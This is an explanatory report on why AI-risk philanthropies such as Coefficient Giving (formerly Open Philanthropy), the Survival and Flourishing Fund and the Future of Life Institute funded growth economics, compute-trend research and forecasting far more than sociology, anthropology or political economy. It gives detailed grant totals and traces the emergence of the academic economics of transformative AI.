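# Why AI risk donors favored economics, growth models and forecasting over other social sciences

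## The donors, the disciplines and the decisions a donor has to make

A small group of philanthropists pays for much of the research on preventing catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI), above all people losing control of very capable systems. Their social science funding has mostly gone to models of how AI could speed up economic growth, measurements of the computing power behind AI, and forecasts. Sociology, anthropology and political economy have received little. Researchers and grantmakers disagree about whether this was a sensible way to spend the money, and the disagreement matters more now that the largest donor's AI budget has grown about sixfold in two years.

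### The donors and their money

AI risk donors are philanthropic funders whose main concern about AI is catastrophic or existential risk. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or could permanently ruin its prospects. The largest of these donors by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It began as a joint project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz set up the project instead of hiring their own foundation staff, and always meant other donors to use its research. The couple still supply most of the money. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, of which a little over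 $200 million came from other donors.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), one reader sorted the fund's 89 recipients by cause and estimated that 86% of its 2025 money went to AI. Tallinn gives more than the fund's rounds show. In *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*, he put his 2024 grants at $51 million, compared with a pledge he had tied to the price of the cryptocurrency ether.

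Cryptocurrency wealth also funded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants. Its *Finances* page names Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded Ethereum, as its largest donor by far because of a gift in 2021. According to the institute's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025, one donor accounted for 99% of the year's revenue, and $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director.

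The Long-Term Future Fund was always much smaller. It started in 2017 inside the Centre for Effective Altruism and made grants of roughly $5,000 to $200,000, many of them to individuals. Its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they would close it and distribute the last $3.7 million or so, with about a quarter going to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

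Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund both work in the tradition of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to find where money and work do the most good. Its followers compare causes as different as malaria and AI on a common scale and try to fund whatever does the most good per extra dollar.

Newer funders have joined them. The table lists the donors' own figures alongside estimates from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants. The donors' figures include those in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

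| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (technical AI safety, security, fieldbuilding) | $351 million | over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (all causes) | $34.9 million | $20–40 million | Survival and Flourishing Fund; Survival and Flourishing Fund |
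| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Future of Life Institute (all grants) | $26.7 million | – | Future of Life Institute |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | *AI safety funder bulletin* |

Longview advises wealthy clients on where to give, Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. The bulletin's figures are often best guesses. Its $350 million for Longview, for instance, comes from doubling a half-year total. It also lists $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, based on a different selection of grants. The bulletin counts some money twice because donors give through one another.

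In 2025 Coefficient Giving spent about ten times as much on AI as the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent on everything, so what AI risk donors funded largely reflects one organization's choices. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers.

Much more money may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported Berger's projection that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since gone public. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

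### Transformative AI and explosive growth

The term "transformative AI" recurs in nearly everything these donors have written about the economy. It means AI whose effect on the economy and society would be at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy adopted the term in 2016, but Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that most readers took it to mean something far milder, like the "fourth industrial revolution". To show the scale intended, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war. Muehlhauser added that the transformation might not be visible immediately. By 1810 the industrial revolution may have been almost certain to play out, though most of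 its effects were still decades away. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more.

Explosive growth is a narrower idea and can be measured. It means that gross world product, the total output of the world economy, grows by at least 30% a year. The present rate is about 3%. An economy that grows at a constant annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 23 years at 3% and just over two and a half years at 30%. In the time today's world economy takes to double, an economy growing at 30% would become about 470 times larger.

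The best-known case for taking seriously the idea that AI could greatly speed up economic growth is a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. According to the summary in Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, the economies of the richest countries have grown about 2% a year since 1900, and Davidson found it plausible that AI able to replace workers in most jobs could raise that rate tenfold by 2100.

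AI could be transformative without causing explosive growth. It could upend warfare or end democratic government in several countries while world output kept growing at 4%. A donor who studies growth to learn about catastrophe is therefore using one possible sign of transformation as a proxy for transformation in general.

### Growth theory, compute trends and forecasting

Growth theory is the branch of economics that explains why output rises over decades. In idea-based growth theory, growth comes from new ideas, and the supply of ideas depends on how many researchers, human or artificial, look for them. If AI can do research, a richer economy can buy more chips, run more artificial researchers, obtain more ideas and become richer still, so growth may accelerate. Whether it does depends on bottlenecks, which are tasks or inputs that nobody can speed up, such as a clinical trial that has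 to follow patients for five years, and that limit total output however fast the rest improves. Such a model predicts the path growth will follow if AI can do certain tasks, but the date when AI can do them has to come from another source.

People who study trends in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, try to help estimate that date. Researchers at groups such as Epoch AI, a Coefficient Giving grantee, estimate how many calculations went into training each notable model, what chips cost and how many exist. Using these trends to predict when transformative AI will arrive also requires an assumption about how much compute is enough. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a model that could automate the hardest and most consequential human tasks, then estimated when a company or government could afford it, allowing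 for better algorithms, cheaper compute and larger budgets. Cotra could check the affordability trends against data, but nobody could measure the compute requirement directly, so that estimate relied on comparisons with biology, chiefly the human brain.

In judgmental forecasting, people assign probabilities to future events, and someone later scores those probabilities against what happened. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Over many questions, people can use the scores to judge whose probabilities deserve trust. The method depends on questions with a clear answer and a date, so a forecast about 2060 can't be scored until then.

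Growth models, compute trends and judgmental forecasts fail in different ways, so a good record with one is weak evidence for the others. A growth model can leave out the bottleneck that matters. A compute trend can be accurate and still be little help to a donor trying to predict wages or wars. A forecaster can be overconfident, or can do well on questions about next year and badly on questions about the next thirty years. People group the three methods together because the same reports often combine them. In 2023, for example, Davidson combined a growth model with compute trends to estimate how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them, and relied on judgment alone for several of the inputs.

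### Other ways to study AI and society

Economics is much wider than growth theory. Labor economists study wages, employment and how workers move between jobs. A labor economist would ask whose pay falls when an AI system takes over half the tasks in an occupation, and how many of those people find comparable work within five years. Institutional economists study the rules and organizations people rely on to trade and invest, such as property law, contracts and firms. An institutional economist might ask whether liability law gives an AI company enough reason to delay a product its own testers doubt.

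Political economy is the study of how power, institutions and economic interests shape one another. A typical question would be how much a government still needs its citizens' consent once most of its revenue comes from a few AI companies and very little from taxes on wages.

Sociologists of technology study how organizations, expectations and social groups shape which technologies people build and how they use them. They might ask how the belief that human-level AI is near came to steer investment and hiring, and whether that belief helps produce the race its holders predict. Anthropologists spend months or years alongside a group and record what its members do, which often differs from what they report in surveys. An anthropologist inside an AI company could study what engineers do when a safety test goes badly the week before a launch.

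The donors favored work that deals with the whole world economy or AI industry, looks years or decades ahead, and ends in a growth rate, a date or a probability. Quantitative methods don't fully explain which fields they favored, since labor economics is as quantitative as growth theory and many political economists work with large datasets.

### What a donor has to decide

One decision is how much to give to AI. In November 2026, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures raised their commitment to the programs that GiveWell recommends to $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028 (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The $1 billion for 2026 is close to what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety that year. For health grants, a donor can use cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares options by the good each is expected to do per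 dollar. For example, GiveWell estimated that a $10 million contraceptive grant would provide about 920,000 couple-years of protection and do roughly 19 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark.

No one can count averted AI catastrophes in this way. A donor needs a probability that the catastrophe happens, some idea of the harm, and an estimate of how far a given sum would lower the probability. Forecasters offer the probability, and growth theorists offer a view of how large and how fast the change from AI could be. The effect of the money depends heavily on how companies, officials and voters respond to what it pays for, which is closer to what political economists and sociologists study.

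Donors also have to decide when to spend. Good Ventures' founders want to spend their fortune within their lifetimes, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, but that still gives them decades. Coefficient Giving says it is moving quickly now because its staff now think that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because new organizations need time to hire and plan before a wave of new donations reaches them. Others see a case for holding some money back. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, discusses why it could be valuable to spend philanthropic money on AI labor during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and progress speeds up sharply.

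Waiting also carries a financial risk. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's fortunes depend heavily on AI. One commenter relayed an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. The decision whether to wait depends directly on dates and probabilities, which is a point in favor of forecasting.

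Choosing individual projects seems to depend more on personal judgment. A growth model is little help in deciding whether a particular team can persuade a regulator, or whether an AI company will act on an audit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does use numbers, but they record its evaluators' opinions. Each evaluator enters a marginal utility function for every applicant, a curve showing how much good they think each further dollar would do, and software simulates how the evaluators would divide the money. Tallinn sets how far to defer to each evaluator and can adjust the result. The choice of evaluators matters a great deal. In 2025 the three on the fund's Freedom Track accounted for $14 million of recommendations and the three on its Fairness Track for $1.8 million, although the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million from each track. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs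 active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The manager who explained the Long-Term Future Fund's closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* thought that grantmakers rarely understand an area deeply without many years of earlier experience in it.

The fields that produce numbers and forecasts may serve these decisions best even if donors chose them for other reasons, such as habit, their own training or the applications that happened to reach them. The donors' motives and the usefulness of the work they funded therefore need separate evidence.

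## What AI risk donors have paid for in the social sciences

Published grant records mostly support the claim that AI risk donors favored forecasting and compute trends over other social science. By October 2026 Coefficient Giving, mostly under its old name, Open Philanthropy, had given about $89 million to five organizations for work on forecasting and compute trends. A search of its AI program's grants found none for sociology. Political science received much more, because Coefficient Giving spent heavily on security and policy research.

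### Forecasting grants

Open Philanthropy began funding forecasting projects in 2015 and made forecasting a separate cause area in 2024. By late 2025 it had made 31 grants worth more than $44 million under that heading, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting*. Coefficient Giving closed the separate fund in March 2026 but still makes forecasting grants from other budgets.

The largest share went to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock's research showed that selecting the best forecasters, training them and combining their estimates can make forecasts of elections and geopolitical crises more accurate. Open Philanthropy paid for planning work in October 2021 and gave the institute $6,305,675 over three years in December 2022. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* gives the purpose as a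 new forecasting platform and research to test different forecasting techniques. The next award, in February 2025, was closer to the donors' main worry. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists $10,080,000 over three years for research on how to forecast existential risks, estimates of those risks, and work on early warning signs. Three small awards added $285,000, more than half for a project that brought together forecasters who disagreed about AI.

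The $44 million leaves out some forecasting work because Open Philanthropy's AI program paid for it. One example is a $1,071,000 grant for a panel of AI experts who estimate how likely harmful AI capabilities are. Open Philanthropy titled this grant *Forecasting Research Initiative — AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, but the recipient appears to be the same institute despite the slightly different name. Two smaller grants paid for forecasts about tests of dangerous AI abilities (*Tripwire Capability Evaluations*) and a way to measure how well language models forecast (*Forecasting Benchmark*). With these grants, the institute's total is about $18.2 million.

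Open Philanthropy lists five grants totaling $11.9 million to Metaculus, a website where anyone can post probabilities for future events. The largest was $5.5 million in May 2022. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* says the hope was that Open Philanthropy and its grantees would get better tools to plan for extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. Two more platform grants followed, $3 million in 2023 and $2.75 million in 2024.

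Two other grants were meant to bring forecasts closer to government. In September 2021 the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland received $7,993,780 over two years to build two forecasting platforms for policymakers, according to Good Ventures' *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*. In 2022 ARLIS and a software company launched INFER, a program with a public website that its founders hoped to extend to classified government sites. The program later moved to RAND, a large policy research organization, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND also received $3.4 million for a forecasting platform, over two years from August 2024. Formally, RAND chose the project, because the money was a gift for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend as he saw fit, according to Good Ventures' *RAND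 Corporation — Forecasting Platform*.

Donors can have reasons other than forecasting for funding a forecasting project. In February 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund paid three founders $200,000 to build Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published the notes behind the decision in *April 2023*. Zhang, who evaluated the application, wanted to draw three strong engineers into effective altruist work and thought they made a good software team. Zhang added that the grant was not, at the time, an investment in prediction markets as such.

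### Compute trends and Epoch AI

Epoch AI has received more than any of the forecasting groups. Its *Funders* page lists nine payments from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, totaling $47.8 million. The first three were $1.96 million in June 2022, $188,558 in February 2023 and $6.9 million in April 2023. Another grant, of $4,132,488, was for two years of general support. Epoch dates it to April 2024, but the funder's text, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, dates it to February 2025. The purpose stated there is to understand the pace of AI progress and help forecast advanced AI and its economic effects.

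The payments then grew. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $8.5 million in April 2025, $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centers, and $22.7 million in October 2026. The October grant is nearly half of everything it has paid Epoch. Tallinn gave $600,000 in January 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $646,000 in 2026.

Some of this money paid for work that few people would call social science. A $70,000 grant went to improving FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems for testing AI models, and another $600,000 went to a compute budget. Epoch's figures on chips and training runs are closer to industry statistics than to social research, though economists and forecasters use them as inputs. Leaving Epoch out cuts the $89 million total roughly in half.

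Even with Epoch included, these sums are small for Coefficient Giving. If the disputed grant belongs to 2025, the institute and Epoch together received about $22.8 million that year, equal to about 6.5% of the $351 million Coefficient Giving reported for AI.

### Research by Open Philanthropy's own staff

Open Philanthropy also employed researchers directly. Their salaries don't appear among its grants, so a count of grants leaves out some of the most influential work.

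Between 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote five major reports on when transformative AI might arrive and what it could do to growth. Three of them were Cotra's compute forecast and Davidson's reports on explosive growth and on the speed of automation. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report compares four ways of estimating how much computing power would match the human brain. Davidson's other 2021 report deliberately left out most technical details of AI. It used the history of other technologies, including some in science and engineering, to estimate how long transformative AI might take to develop, and then considered how more researchers or more compute might shorten that time.

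Several of the reports build on one another. Cotra used Carlsmith's work on the brain to help estimate how much compute transformative AI would need, and Davidson used an estimate of that kind to model how quickly automation would spread. A donor who had paid for the early reports had a reason to pay for the next one, and for Epoch's data, which could replace some of the guesses in them. Sociology and political economy had no similar series for a new project to extend.

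Economists reviewed the explosive growth report, and Davidson published the reviews and his exchanges with some of the skeptics. The list carries a warning that the writings don't represent an institutional view and that staff disagree about much of their content. Most of the other entries are about how AI systems might seek power or deceive people, and several are philosophical essays. The list has no field study of an AI company or a regulator.

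### Which disciplines the donors invited

A call for proposals shows which applicants a donor had in mind before any arrived. Open Philanthropy issued one for "capacity-building", by which it meant training people, supporting those already in the field and spreading knowledge about transformative AI. The call gives six examples of events that its staff might want to fund:

- a retreat for law students interested in AI risks;
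- a conference for academics and practitioners in AI safety and AI ethics;
- a conference for economists on transformative AI, using the tools of economics;
- a workshop for people who evaluate the capabilities of language models;
- a workshop on how to govern explosive growth driven by AI;
- a networking event for entrepreneurs interested in AI safety.

Economics is the only social science on the list, and the workshop on explosive growth starts from an economic scenario. Elsewhere, the call lists five fields for capacity building: technical alignment research, model evaluation and forecasting, AI governance and policy, information security, and the economics of AI. Sociology, anthropology and political science aren't among them. A sociologist would probably fit best at the conference on safety and ethics, since AI ethics draws on sociology and on science and technology studies, which examines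 how research and technology affect society and vice versa.

Open Philanthropy wrote in the call that its list of fields was far from complete. It asked for people from outside computer science and wanted events that reached new audiences or brought together groups with different views. It also suggested a book about how society might look before, during and after the arrival of transformative AI. All the event examples were hypothetical, and Open Philanthropy said it had funded few events of this type, so the examples are better evidence of what its staff thought of than of what it funded. Academic economists later received grants through other programs.

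The AI governance program had its own call for proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists its six areas as technical governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis with threat modeling. The notice *Request for Proposals*, for a version with a January 2026 deadline, lists much the same areas. Most of them suit a political scientist who studies treaties or regulation. An organizational sociologist could propose a study of how AI companies follow their own safety policies, but would have to recognize that "frontier company policy" covers such a study.

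In 2026, Coefficient Giving issued a broader call, offering $10 million to $30 million for research, policy work and fieldbuilding on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice to its researchers, states that the call was not for new AI tools. Development economists and anthropologists who study health care could both qualify, but the call's subject is human welfare in an age of advanced AI, which is broader than catastrophic risk.

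### Sociology, anthropology and political science in the grant records

Sociology's absence from Open Philanthropy's AI program is the clearest gap. The evidence of a gap is weaker for anthropology, science and technology studies, and political economy. None of them appears in the stated purpose of the grants above or among the fields in the two calls, but any of them could have received a small grant under another label.

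Political science is the main exception. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank on technology and national and international security. That is more than the forecasting program had spent in total by late 2025. The grant text, as reproduced in the funding directory Granted AI, names Matheny, who later ran RAND, as the center's first head. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center received another $6 million, again as a gift that Matheny directed, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*.

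The table sets those grants beside the money for forecasting and compute trends.

| Recipient | Work | Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving total |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Security policy | $55 million |
| Epoch AI | Compute trends, data and benchmarks | $47.8 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasting research | $18.2 million |
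| Metaculus | Forecasting platform and tournaments | $11.9 million |
| ARLIS | Forecasting platforms | $8.0 million |
| RAND | Security policy | $6 million |
| RAND | Forecasting platform | $3.4 million |

The table covers only the grants described here, and RAND also received other money. The donors do not seem to have ignored politics, but they mostly funded policy analysis for officials, such as what a rival state can build or which export rule would work. Political economists tend to ask who gains from a rule, who had the power to write it and whether it will last. A think tank can study those questions, but the Georgetown grant was for technical analysis and advice.

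Other donors made smaller exceptions. The Long-Term Future Fund paid Noemi Dreksler at the Centre for the Governance of AI for two years of public and expert surveys, according to ARM Fund's *Grants*. Surveys are a standard tool of sociologists and political scientists.

In the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the choice of evaluators seems to have mattered more than any policy about disciplines. The fund recommended about $3 million for three forecasting organizations (the AI Futures Project, Metaculus and Sage) and about $1.9 million for five groups closer to social science (the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Oxford China Policy Lab, the AI & Democracy Foundation, the Plurality Institute and a responsible AI lab at Cornell). The six Main Track evaluators recommended $2.2 million for the forecasters and $351,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, but nothing for the other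 four groups. The remaining recommendations came from the Fairness and Freedom Tracks and from an average of all the evaluators' views.

The Main Track's evaluators may have given a zero only because they expected someone else to pay. But the two newer tracks clearly widened the range of recipients, though that was not their purpose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* explains that the fund added them in 2024 because it feared that seeking bipartisan agreement would leave fairness and freedom under-represented. Grants on AI and concentrated power, which have grown since 2023, are another exception.

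All these counts miss some work. Nearly every recommendation in the 2025 round was for general support, which lets the recipient decide how to spend the money. If the Centre for the Governance of AI hired a sociologist with it, the grant record wouldn't show it. Open Philanthropy typically didn't publish its contracts with outside suppliers. It made an exception for a $121,124 forecasting contract, whose text survives in Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*. At the Long-Term Future Fund, 52 grantees asked that their grants not be publicly reported in the 16 months that Bergal and colleagues covered. Those grants came to $1.41 million, about 11% of what the fund recommended in that time. Gaps of this size could hide a few dozen small grants to sociologists and anthropologists, but are unlikely to hide an organization funded on Epoch's scale.

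### Technical problems before social ones

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic history of these donors by Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff, describes the sector's giving as "unusually focused on technical, rather than social issues". Campos has inside knowledge of the sector as the founder of SaferAI, a nonprofit for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $311,000 in 2025. Schiff studies technology policy.

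One explanation for donors' focus on economics, growth models and forecasting lies with the people who first worked on AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute treated the danger mainly as the problem of making a very capable machine share human values. The communities around them valued systematic, quantitative reasoning. Effective altruists later brought much more money and a habit of asking what would have happened without a grant. If ten teams are already pursuing an idea, funding an eleventh may change little, even if its work is good.

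Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI shows how hard that question can be to answer. Critics argued that the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up dangerous technology. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant had little effect on the pace of AI and may have bought some influence over safety. A donor choosing between these accounts would need to know how investors and OpenAI's leaders would have behaved if Open Philanthropy had refused, which nobody can observe.

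Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare framed their causes as social problems early on, which gave ordinary people something to do and made protest and public pressure obvious tools. Campos and Schiff give the example of Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner with few resources who won changes from large companies. Spira talked regularly with their employees while threatening the companies with damaging advertisements and demonstrations. Campos and Schiff argue that AI risk donors would find Spira's approach harder to copy because they have no mass movement behind them and many are personally close to the people who run AI companies.

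The chapter presents a history and an argument but doesn't count grants by discipline. It contrasts technical issues with social ones, so it supports the view that computer science came first but can't show that donors preferred economists to sociologists. It also describes a rapid move into policy and governance after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but some of that move had started earlier. The Georgetown center's $55 million dates from 2019 and equals a sixth of the $330 million that the chapter gives as the total of Open Philanthropy's AI grants by 2023.

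## Who paid for the academic economics of transformative AI

AI risk donors also funded university economists, but usually gave them much less than they gave forecasters. Around 2024, several well-known economists began to treat transformative AI as its own research field. By the end of 2025, the field had a research agenda, a center at the University of Virginia and a conference run by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the leading network of academic economists in the United States. AI risk donors had supplied the field's definition of transformative AI and supported some of its economists early on, but the Sloan Foundation and Microsoft paid for the conference.

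### The Global Priorities Institute and the Forethought Foundation

The donors' largest investment in academic economists was probably the Global Priorities Institute, which opened at the University of Oxford in January 2018. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied questions that matter to people trying to do the most good. EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* says the institute started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors. Open Philanthropy puts that first grant at £2.4 million (about $3.1 million) over five years.

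Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* lists a further $3.3 million in April 2020 to hire more fellows in philosophy or economics. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy then gave $3.3 million in 2021. It gave $2.3 million in 2022 and $5.6 million in 2023, including $3.1 million that Good Ventures dates to October. These grants total about $17.6 million, nearly as much as the Forecasting Research Institute has received, but they paid for all of the Global Priorities Institute's disciplines.

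Only a small part of the Global Priorities Institute's (GPI) funding seems to have gone to the economics of AI. The institute hired two economists and two philosophers as postdoctoral researchers in autumn 2020, and three more philosophers in its next round of hiring, according to *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*. *History of GPI* lists more than 40 economics papers by staff, affiliates and outside authors, but only five are under the heading of AI. Most of the others are about how to value the welfare of future people, how population growth or decline affects living standards, how donors should coordinate, and how officials respond to evidence.

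Two of the five AI papers are about growth, and affiliates wrote or co-wrote both. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones modeled how much existential risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, reviews growth models. The institute first released it as a working paper. Trammell also worked with Leopold Aschenbrenner on whether growth makes a catastrophe more or less likely over time. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so a richer society may choose to spend more on safety.

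The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) lists questions the institute's economists wanted to study next, including how likely bottlenecks are to prevent explosive growth and whether skill at short-run forecasts carries over to other kinds. It also includes questions of political economy, such as how advanced AI would affect political institutions and how those institutions should govern powerful private organizations, though part of this topic is framed as a question about what economic models predict. The economists favored topics that others had barely studied, because they thought research on a question has diminishing returns, and noted that important work had already been done in economics on AI and labor markets.

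A second organization, the Forethought Foundation, funded graduate students. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, started it in 2018 inside the Centre for Effective Altruism. It set out to fund economics and philosophy, and hoped to expand to the humanities and other social sciences within a few years. Open Philanthropy gave it about $349,000 to promote academic research on global priorities.

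The hoped-for broadening had barely begun by 2022. Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* has biographies of that year's 37 fellows. About half were economists, and most of the rest were philosophers. Politics, psychology and law had one fellow each, and sociology and anthropology had none. Several of the economists were interested in political economy, and a few worked on AI or automation. Basil Halperin, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed monetary economics, long-run growth and theory among his interests.

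The foundation closed in 2024 because its leaders changed direction. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) reports that Forethought spent part of the year to June 2024 exploring how to navigate a possibly rapid transition to superintelligent AI, made this its central focus, and recruited a new executive director. In effect, an organization that had paid outside academics became a small team doing its own research under the shorter name Forethought. Its parent charity had separately decided in November 2023 to spin out all its projects and eventually wind down.

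Forethought's fellowship became part of a joint Oxford fellowship for philosophy and economics students. The Global Priorities Institute ran no fellowship in 2024 and planned the next round for 2025, but closed at the end of July that year. Its staff gave no reason for the closure in their history of the institute. Money may have been short, since the last of the Open Philanthropy grants above dates from October 2023, but the institute had other donors. By the time it closed, 14 of its economics trainees had gone on to universities such as Berkeley, Chicago and the London School of Economics.

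### Direct grants for the economics of AI

A few much smaller grants were specifically for economists who worked on AI or growth. In August 2021 Open Philanthropy gave Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute $30,000 for a survey asking economists how likely global growth was to increase significantly, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute*. The survey used economists as forecasters, and Open Philanthropy was already funding similar work elsewhere. The same year, AI risk donors gave Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia, $71,500 for a course.

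The field took clearer shape in March 2024, when economists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, for a workshop on the economics of transformative AI. A white paper followed later that year. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal thanked the workshop's participants and credited Halperin and Trammell with research assistance. Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and has studied the economic effects of computers for decades. Ajay Agrawal teaches at the University of Toronto's business school.

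Much of the white paper's basic vocabulary came from AI risk donors. It used the definition of transformative AI that Holden Karnofsky had written for Open Philanthropy in 2016. It listed annual growth of at least 30% as one possible sign that such AI had arrived, citing Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth. To show how quickly expectations were changing, it cited Metaculus, a forecasting site that Open Philanthropy was funding, where the median forecast for a general AI system had moved from 2062 to 2032 in about four years.

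Besides growth, the white paper recommended that economists track wages, the share of income that goes to workers, how concentrated industries are, and the gaps between rich and poor countries. It also suggested watching interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so a widespread belief in AI-driven growth should push long-term rates up.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab paid for the white paper, but some of its support for the project may have come from Jaan Tallinn. Longterm Wiki's *Gift in support of Erik Brynjolfsson’s work at Stanford* lists a $400,000 gift from Tallinn in 2024, with "Economics Of Transformative AI" as the recipient. Korinek had a different link to AI risk donors, through an affiliation with the Centre for the Governance of AI.

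Korinek's next known grant from an AI risk donor was $109,564 from the Future of Life Institute for research on the economics of transformative AI (Future of Life Institute, *University of Virginia*, 2025). In August 2025 Korinek announced a new center at Virginia, the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, with Halperin and another economist there, Lee Lockwood. Perez, in *A&S Economic Professor Named to TIME100 AI List*, credits the university's College and Graduate School of Arts & Sciences with supporting the launch and mentions no outside donor. The new center may have benefited indirectly from the Future of Life Institute's grant, which had gone to Korinek's research at the same university six months earlier.

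Funding for the survey and the course, Tallinn's gift and the Future of Life Institute's grant add up to about $611,000, roughly what Epoch AI received in a single grant for a compute budget. Other money surely reached these economists through general grants to the organizations they worked with, but donors set aside very little specifically for this field.

### What the NBER conference asked economists to assume

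The NBER conference took place at Stanford on September 18 and 19, 2025, with Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek as organizers. That month the three also released a shorter version of their agenda as an NBER working paper. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, named nine "Grand Challenges":

- economic growth;
- innovation;
- income distribution;
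- decision-making power;
- geoeconomics, or how economic strength affects relations between states;
- information flows;
- safety risks;
- human well-being;
- transition dynamics, meaning how the economy gets from here to there.

*Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, published the agenda in 2026.

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recall in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that Brynjolfsson asked the conference's authors to suspend disbelief and assume that transformative AI exists. The example was Anthropic head Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of AI systems, each at least as able as the world's brightest people in virtually every intellectual field and working 10 to 100 times faster. The authors then had to work out what that would mean for their own specialty.

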